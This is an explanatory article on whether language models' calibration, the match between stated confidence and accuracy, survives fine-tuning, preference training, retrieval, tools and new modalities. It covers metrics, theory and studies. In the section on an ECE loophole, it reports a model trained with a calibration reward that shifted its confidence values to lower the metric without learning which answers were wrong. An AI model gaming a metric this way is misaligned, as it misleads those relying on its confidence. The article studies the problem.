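# Does a language model's calibration survive fine-tuning, retrieval, tools and new modalities?

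## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right, measured over many answers. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct, and the two percentages also match at every other confidence level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older comparison with weather forecasting, in which it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%.

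Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that states 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A model that always states 10% and is right 10% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. In practice, a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the most accurate model scores 54.8% with a calibration error of 39 points, while the runner-up scores 46.5% with an error of 20 points.

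Developers usually modify a model by training it further, connecting it to a search engine, letting it run code or giving it photographs. Each change can affect the model's accuracy, its confidence or both, and the model stays calibrated only if the two still match. Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

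### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to an option's letter can be read as its confidence in that option, so a probability of 0.7 on the letter B means 70% confidence in B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters this way and found the largest well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. But accuracy and calibration both got markedly worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above".

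Longer answers are harder to read. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of the token probabilities tends to shrink as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take their geometric mean instead. This adjusts for length but not for paraphrase. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model spreads its probability across all of them.

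To measure sampling-based confidence, a researcher asks the model the same question many times, counts paraphrases as one answer, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten samples amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call a model semantically calibrated when its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where this confidence is 70%. The method requires many runs per question, and they needed a second model to sort the answers by meaning.

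Verbalized confidence is much easier to obtain, because you just ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase it gives. This works on any system that returns text and is usually the only confidence figure a user can get, but it is coarse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on mathematics problems. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

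A model can also forecast its own success before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They distinguished this from P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when judging an answer it has already proposed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, although most gave somewhat higher forecasts to the tasks they could do. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that when models reason at length, confidence stated beforehand rests on the question alone, while confidence stated afterwards can also use the reasoning and the answer.

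A model can be well calibrated on one of these readings and poorly calibrated on another. The models that Kadavath and colleagues found well calibrated on lettered options were poorly calibrated on P(True) unless the prompt included worked examples. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. When that text was a bare question, mean token confidence was 0.149 and fell below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, mean token confidence was 0.732 and exceeded accuracy in all 20. The same answers can therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on the text before them. In 8 of the 20 combinations,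 changing that text also reversed whether stated or token confidence had the smaller calibration error. Comparing a model's calibration before and after a change therefore requires the same reading, taken the same way both times.

### The metrics, and a loophole in the most common one

To compare confidence with accuracy, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and look at each bin separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the bins, weighted by how many answers each one holds:

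ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The value depends on how the researcher draws the bins and is noisy on a small test. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam uses a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, giving large gaps more weight, so its figures are not directly comparable with ECE.

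A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence on every one has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into a single bin where confidence equals accuracy. But its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. A second model with the same overall accuracy might state 90% confidence on half the questions and get 90% of them right, then state 30% on the other half and get 30% right. Its ECE is also zero, but it is more useful because its confidence separates the answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

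The Brier score does separate the pair. It is the mean squared difference between confidence p and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model that always states 60% scores 0.24, and the one that states 90% or 30% scores 0.15. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. However, it combines several aspects of performance. A model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, so a change that only raises accuracy can lower the score without making the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

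AUROC measures that ability, which researchers call discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(confidence on right > confidence on wrong) + ½ Pr(the two are equal)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, counting a tie as half a win. The model that always states 60% ties on every draw, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The model that states 90% or 30% gets 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it, however inflated they become.

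This loophole also occurs in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalized miscalibration. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had moved its answers among a few confidence values until its average confidence was about right, without learning which answers were wrong.

Two simpler measures are the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, and confidence on wrong answers, which is mean confidence over the answers that turn out to be false. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the second measure "mean confidence on incorrect predictions" (MCIP) in *The Confidence Dichotomy*.

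### Abstention

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". With a calibrated confidence, one can work out when it pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues propose writing such a threshold into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points. The rule is only as good as the confidence it works on: if the answers a model states at just over 90% are right 60% of the time, following the rule loses 3 points on average with each of them.

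Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score, and the accuracy score doesn't show how often the model guessed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

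Experiments give only partial support for reading a higher abstention rate as better calibration. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o four-option questions, first without and then with the choice to abstain. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, against 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than the difficulty of the questions did, so confidence helps determine *which* questions a model declines.

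If a model abstains more often after some change, the change may have altered its response to a phrase in the prompt without affecting its calibration. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the threshold for answering written into the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that larger models answered nearly everything even when the prompt set the penalty for a mistake at 100 times the reward for a right answer, including a model whose stated confidence averaged about 50%.

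### When the measures disagree

Suppose a developer tests a model on the same questions before and after some change. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, mean confidence rises from 70% to 85%, and mean confidence on wrong answers rises from 65% to 80%.

Suppose also that every bin is overconfident. Then every gap in the ECE formula has the same sign, so ECE equals the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It falls from 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 to 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. Calibration has improved by the standard metric, even though the model now assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers.

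The averages leave open how the answers are spread, and one can fill in the details so that the other metrics improve too. Take 200 questions and let the model use two levels of confidence each time:

| | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Before | 90% | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| After | 75% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After | 95% | 100 | 80 | 20 |

These counts reproduce all the averages above, and they give:

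| Measure | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.25 | better |
| Brier score | 0.31 | 0.27 | better |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.71 | better |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 0.65 | 0.80 | higher |

A user who acts on any answer with at least 70% confidence would act on 100 answers before the change, 45 of them wrong, and on all 200 after it, 80 of them wrong. Right answers also rise from 55 to 120, so whether the user is worse off depends on how heavily mistakes count. If a right answer gains one point, a 70% threshold implies that a mistake loses 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. With those weights, the user's total falls from −50 to about −67, even though the model improved on three metrics and on accuracy.

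Calibration also shouldn't be judged only by confidence on wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 80% has 80% confidence on its mistakes, and if it becomes more accurate and stays calibrated, that figure goes up. The two averages in the example also cover different mistakes, 120 before and 80 after, and the errors that remain may be the most persuasive ones. Xuan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the questions that a model gets wrong in every setting they test. They found the same pattern in real data when they gave a model a search tool and trained it to use the tool. On a set of everyday search queries, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%, and confidence on the questions missed in every setting rose from 0.879 to 0.948.

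"Did calibration survive?" therefore has no answer until somebody names the measure.

### What developers change

Some changes alter a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These changes usually start from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good replies. Preference training uses human or model judgments of which answer is better. Narrow fine-tuning focuses on a single subject or task.

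A developer can also change the information a model has when it answers, without changing its weights. A closed-book model answers only from its weights. With retrieval, a search system finds documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An agent works in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading what they return.

The last kind of change is to the form of the input, when a question comes as a photograph, a chart or a recording instead of text.

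Real products often combine new weights with new information. A search agent trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) has both, so a before-and-after test cannot separate their effects on its confidence. Xuan and colleagues added an intermediate setting in which the model could search but its weights were unchanged. On the same search queries, accuracy in that setting was 34.3% and confidence on wrong answers was 0.901, so about a third of the rise in confidence came with the search tool and the rest with the training.

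## Why would changing a model change its calibration?

Developers train base models to predict text, and the calibration that Kadavath and colleagues measured was a by-product. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from the loss a base model is trained on, provided that the model can predict its own answers and that the questions resemble its training text. A developer who changes a model can change the loss or break either condition.

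### A miscalibrated model could lower its loss

Base training penalizes a model by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. For a question and its answer, this is

loss = −log p(answer | question)

The loss is near zero when the model gave the answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

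Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its most common answer, with all paraphrases counted together, and that this answer is right 60% of the time. A simple correction would lower the loss. Whenever confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3, so that the top answer holds 60%. Using natural logarithms, the loss rises by 0.154 on the questions where the top answer is right and falls by 0.288 on the others. The average change is

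0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

The model doesn't have to learn a single new fact to gain this. It only has to be less sure.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the connection also runs the other way. Let c be the model's confidence in its top answer to a question x, and let τ be any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. The corrected model p_τ multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by e^τ(c) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With y as the reference answer and E as the average over questions, the theorem is:

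the model is calibrated ⇔ E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p_τ(y | x)] for every rule τ

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for raising or lowering its confidence, based only on how confident it already is, would reduce its loss. This property is called local loss optimality. It is local because the comparison is only with adjusted versions of the same model, so a model with low accuracy can still have it.

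One line of algebra shows why the theorem holds. Among questions with confidence c and accuracy a, a correction of size τ changes the average loss by

log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small reduction in confidence lowers the loss, and if it falls short, a small increase does. When the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no correction of any size lowers the loss. The possible reduction in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. A ten-point error adds about 0.02 to the loss, as above, but a two-point error adds less than 0.001, so removing the last few points of miscalibration improves the loss very little.

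The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which proved a version for predictions with two outcomes. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler argument that considers only one correction, scaling up or down the probability of every text above a single threshold. If some rescaling would lower the loss, training hasn't reached a local minimum. This result is weaker than a low ECE because it covers calibration at only one threshold.

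### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish that training will find these corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to get from a base model to calibration, and they have only partial proofs of them:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answers, the corrections are easy to learn | Proof that a network could represent them, but not that it would learn them |
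| Base training leaves no easy correction unused | Assumption, with a proof of a related result |
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction would lower its loss | Full proof |

The assumption about training can fail even when the loss favors true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of an outcome. In their example, half the cases belong to one class and are spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a scale, and the other half belong to a second class and are spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true chance of each class is 50%, but the fitted curve slopes through that region and gives a different probability at each point. Predicting 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression fits a sloped curve because it has a lower loss, and a sloped S-curve can't be flat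 in the middle.

A large neural network can represent many more corrections than an S-curve can. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that if a simple correction would still help, further training would find it. The related proof concerns the network with the lowest possible loss within a family, and training may not reach that network.

The loss on new text is what matters here. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Developers trained the classifiers on small datasets until they fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their loss on new images could still be reduced easily. Base language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it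 rises.

The remaining difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely in every possible wording, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onward. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the adjustment exactly: the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by a factor proportional to

1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) × g

where g is the chance that the finished answer will match the top answer in meaning if the model continues from that token. If the model can compute c and g, a small circuit added to the network can make the correction. So the model has to be able to predict what it will answer, both from the question alone and as it writes. It doesn't have to know whether the answer is right.

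### Testing the account

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. For each question they put five worked examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers. They asked the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the math problems, with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering.

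Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Sentence answers were a harder test because the worked examples varied their phrasing to encourage many wordings of the same answer. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration error also did not correlate with accuracy. These results are consistent with the idea that a model has to predict its own answers to be well calibrated, but doesn't have to get them right.

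Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. Such models have often gone through several kinds of training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. A smaller comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues comes closer to doing so. It used three existing models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version tuned on example replies, and that tuned version after further training by direct preference optimization (DPO). Tuning on example replies uses cross-entropy loss, as base training does, while DPO raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

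This is good evidence that the damage came with the DPO stage, but it comes from a single lineage. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues conclude more broadly that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically break this calibration", even though the model tuned only on example replies stayed fairly well calibrated. In the body of the paper, they make the more careful prediction that training by reward or preference *can* break calibration, since the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training but doesn't rule it out.

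Chain-of-thought reasoning also broke calibration in base models, even though their weights had not changed. On the math problems, they were calibrated when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed on it. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems.

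The proposed reason is that a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per GSM8K question from a base model, removed any reasoning, and trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) to produce the same distribution of final answers directly from the question. They then measured how much the adapter's distribution still differed from the base model's. This needs no answer key because the adapter is trained only to match the model's own answers.

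Across five Qwen2.5 models and three response styles, models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The evidence is limited to 15 points from one model family and one dataset. Prediction gap and calibration error were both large only in the chain-of-thought runs and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Most of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between reasoning first and answering directly. Without chain-of-thought, only the smallest model shows the same link.

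### A reward for right answers puts no price on false confidence

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a notation that makes the consequence easy to see. Let a model state confidence c in an answer whose true chance of being right is p. It receives f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong, so its expected reward is

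E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

With f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0, the expected reward is p, regardless of c. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average whether it states 60%, 99% or 5%. The reward doesn't favor overconfidence in what the model states, but the stated number can drift as training changes other things. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes adding a term based on the Brier score, which makes the expected reward highest when c equals p.

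Sampling-based confidence is different, because the reward pushes it in a definite direction. Suppose two candidate answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, and the model gives the likelier one with probability q. Its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

With q = 0.6, a calibrated model gets an expected reward of 0.52, while a model that always gives the likelier answer gets 0.60. Repeated samples from the second model show 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Its expected cross-entropy loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to an answer that is right 40% of the time. *SanSi* (2026) states the general result that, for a model choosing among fixed options, expected reward is highest when all the probability is on one option. The reward therefore trains the model to choose the likelier answer, but not to give that answer an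 accurate probability.

Wrong answers can become concentrated too. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that every wrong answer earns a reward of zero, whether or not it agrees with the other wrong answers. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer and appear as confident as when it is right. "I don't know" also earns zero, so this reward discourages abstention, as most benchmarks do.

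How far a model follows these incentives depends on the training run. The right-or-wrong reward permits a large loss of calibration, and Yu and colleagues say it degrades calibration, but they measured only small changes. They trained three open models on 10,000 questions with this reward and computed confidence from how much each model's repeated answers agreed. Average ECE over four question sets went from 0.173 to 0.186 for the Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen, and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. Training did affect the Llama model, whose accuracy on the kind of questions it trained on rose from 19% to 31%.

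### What the account predicts for each kind of change

Nakkiran and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models and chain-of-thought reasoning. They did not test narrow fine-tuning, retrieved documents, tools, agents, images or sound, so the predictions below about those cases are inferences from their conditions.

The account also excludes verbalized confidence. Cross-entropy loss does train the probability of writing "90%", but it matches that probability to how often "90%" comes next in similar text, not to how often the model's own answers are right. An experiment on verbalized confidence therefore can't confirm or refute the account by itself.

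Instruction tuning and narrow fine-tuning on example replies keep the cross-entropy loss, so calibration should survive on questions like those in the tuning data, as it largely did in the Mistral comparison. But if a developer trains on a small dataset of a few thousand examples many times over, the loss on those examples can keep falling after the loss on new ones has begun to rise. The model can then become overconfident, as the older image classifiers did. The fine-tuning loss also doesn't cover questions on other subjects, so nothing corrects errors in confidence there.

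**Preference training and reinforcement learning.** The theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because neither training objective requires an answer's probability to match how often it is right. The theorem doesn't imply any particular size or direction of error. The reward argument implies that sampling-based confidence should rise toward 100% as training concentrates the model's samples on fewer answers, while stated confidence could rise or fall.

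Retrieval adds a document to the model's input without changing its weights. This may make the model's answer *easier* for it to predict, since it can copy from the document. But calibration can fail when retrieved text resembles training text and is less reliable. Suppose that passages of a certain kind contained the right answer 95% of the time in training, but similar-looking passages returned by a search system contain it only 70% of the time. A model that still puts 95% of its probability on the passage's answer is now 25 points overconfident, even if it predicts its own answers perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a failure of this type on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike typical training text. Further cross-entropy training on retrieved passages could correct the error, but only if the model can distinguish those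 passages from the more reliable kind.

**Tools and agents.** A model usually can't predict what a program will print before running it. When calibration is measured over whole runs, tool use therefore resembles chain-of-thought reasoning, and we shouldn't expect the mechanism that calibrates a base model to work. Whether confidence is too high or too low depends on how the runs vary. If separate runs make different mistakes but most often reach the right answer, sampling-based confidence will be too low. If a search engine returns the same misleading page every time, the runs will agree on a wrong answer and confidence will be too high. Once the tool's output is in the input, the final answer is easy to predict again. As with retrieval, calibration then depends on whether such output was equally reliable in training. A long agentic task repeats the problem at every step. Many agents have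 also been trained with reinforcement learning, which is a second reason the mechanism can fail.

**Images and sound.** The theorem doesn't require questions to be text. A model should be calibrated on photographs or recordings if its developer trained it with cross-entropy loss on enough similar ones and it can predict its own answer. Blurred photographs, or recordings with accents that were rare in training, would not be similar enough. Training on images also changes the weights the model uses for text, so its calibration on text questions can drift unless the training data still includes plenty of text for the loss to keep correcting its confidence.

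## Does calibration survive fine-tuning and preference training?

Fine-tuning and preference training usually make a model's calibration worse. Some of the earliest evidence came from OpenAI, which plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model's weights after base training. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and confidence was the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's confidence matched much less well. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate collection of exams, so a change in ability probably doesn't explain the loss of calibration.

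GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training. People compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI plotted calibration only before and after post-training, so the plots don't show which part of post-training made calibration worse.

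A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in an RLHF model of their own, and a very simple correction largely removed it. They raised the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose a model puts 95% on one of four options and splits the rest evenly. At a temperature of 2.5, the 95% falls to 63%, but that option is still the model's answer. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three sets of questions.

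A temperature adds no information about any particular question. If one setting works on three tests, the RLHF model must still have been giving higher probabilities to the answers that were more likely to be right, though the probabilities were inflated. Training can also destroy the information that separates a model's likely mistakes from its right answers. This lowers AUROC, and rescaling can't restore the information. If the information survives, the damage is only in how the model expresses it, with probabilities that are too high or a confident guess instead of "I don't know". Kadavath and colleagues' result points to this milder problem, though they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

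In 2023, researchers also found that the stated confidence of chat models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. This compares two measures of confidence in the same tuned model, so it doesn't show that tuning left stated confidence as well calibrated as before. Testing that would also require the base model's stated confidence.

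### Which stage does the damage?

Most chat models go through instruction tuning first and preference training afterwards, and researchers disagree about which is to blame.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning generally worsened calibration. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta, for three passes over one of two datasets, which they cut to the same size. Alpaca consists of instructions and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. The researchers measured ECE on ordinary text prediction, on the names of people, places and things in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU. Alpaca worsened calibration more than OpenAssistant did, perhaps because its examples are so alike, and further passes usually made calibration worse still.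 On MMLU, however, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass and deteriorated only later. This is consistent with the overfitting expected from repeated training on a small dataset.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model and found no significant further rise in ECE. This is only weak evidence that preference training doesn't harm calibration. To save computing power, they trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights, and their instruction-tuning experiments suggest that LoRA limits the harm. In those experiments, further passes over the instruction data with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001. The RLHF run also started from a model that instruction tuning on Alpaca had already miscalibrated.

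Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference training and propose a mechanism. Let m measure how far DPO has raised a preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss on that pair of replies is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

This is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, so it keeps falling however far the model goes. If 70% of people preferred one reply and the data contained all their votes, the loss would have a minimum where the model matched the 70%. With only one vote per pair there is no such stopping point. The model can end up favoring the preferred reply more strongly than people do:

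π(preferred) ÷ [π(preferred) + π(rejected)] > share of people who prefer it

Here π is the probability the model gives to a reply. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mix of general, medical and science questions. They call the problem "universal", but they chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated. Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used a version called Tulu as a harder case. They compare the pre-trained, supervised and DPO stages only for Tulu. Tulu and the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared are two lineages with calibration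 measured before and after DPO.

The measured effect of tuning on calibration also depends heavily on the method used, as Oh and Hwang (2024) found in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* They compared base and tuned versions of seven open models on five multiple-choice tests. When they read confidence from the probability of each option's full text, ECE sometimes improved after tuning, as it did for OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and for Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

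These improvements vanished under static calibration error (SCE), which measures the calibration of every option's probability instead of only the chosen one's. Suppose a model always puts 70% on A and 30% on B, and the right answer is A 70% of the time and B, C or D 10% of the time each. Its ECE is zero, because it chooses A with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. But B's probability is 20 points too high, and C's and D's are 10 points too low. Averaged over the four options, its SCE is 0.10.

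Oh and Hwang also read confidence from the option letters, which avoids the overlap between options that share most of their text, such as "2.2×10¹¹ kg" and "2.2×10¹⁴ kg". With letters and SCE, calibration got worse for every model on every test. Oh and Hwang describe these as stricter conditions, but they settled on SCE after seeing that it rose consistently. When they used the lowest token probability in each option's text instead, SCE still improved in four cases, by 1% to 6%. The finding of consistent harm therefore holds only when SCE is combined with option letters.

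| Study | Models | Comparison | Confidence read from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | One model after instruction tuning, then after RLHF | Next-token and option-letter probability | ECE rises with tuning, then stays level |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four chat models, 7–8 billion parameters | Mostly finished models | Option-letter probability | ECE of 0.14 to 0.20 after preference training |
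| Oh and Hwang | Seven open models | Base model and finished model | Option text or letter | Mixed with ECE, always worse with letters and SCE |

The three studies hardly contradict each other. Only Zhu and colleagues trained the models themselves, and their RLHF run was too mild to rule out preference training as a cause of miscalibration. Oh and Hwang compare models before and after all of post-training, so their result is compatible with either fine-tuning or preference training being the cause. Xiao and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism, but their sample was selected.

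Calibration after fine-tuning also depends on the test questions, because cross-entropy loss should protect it only on questions that resemble the tuning examples. Alpaca's open-ended instructions look little like MMLU. Calibration improved when Xiao and colleagues used supervised training to repair it, with multiple-choice questions like the ones in their test. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 across seven benchmark tasks and five models, so training added information about which answers were wrong in those experiments. The same paper argues that DPO and reinforcement learning cause overconfidence because a model can exploit the reward.

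### Instruction tuning alone, in many languages

A cleaner test of instruction tuning is to apply it to a base model and stop there. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, did this with three open models and two large instruction datasets, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture. They then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 and offers up to ten options per question. Confidence was the relative probability of each candidate answer. Their average ECEs were:

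| Model | Test | Base | After OpenHermes | After Tulu3Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Gemma2-2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

Instruction tuning without preference training raised ECE in ten of the twelve comparisons, so it can worsen calibration by itself, at least on questions unlike the tuning examples. The size of the effect varied widely. Tuning on OpenHermes multiplied the Gemma model's ECE on GlobalMMLU by six but barely changed Mistral's.

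Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison also used Mistral-7B as the base model, and the version tuned on example replies stayed fairly well calibrated. The two studies measured confidence differently and used different questions, but both found that Mistral's calibration holds up well under supervised tuning. Gemma's result is a good reason not to assume the same of other models.

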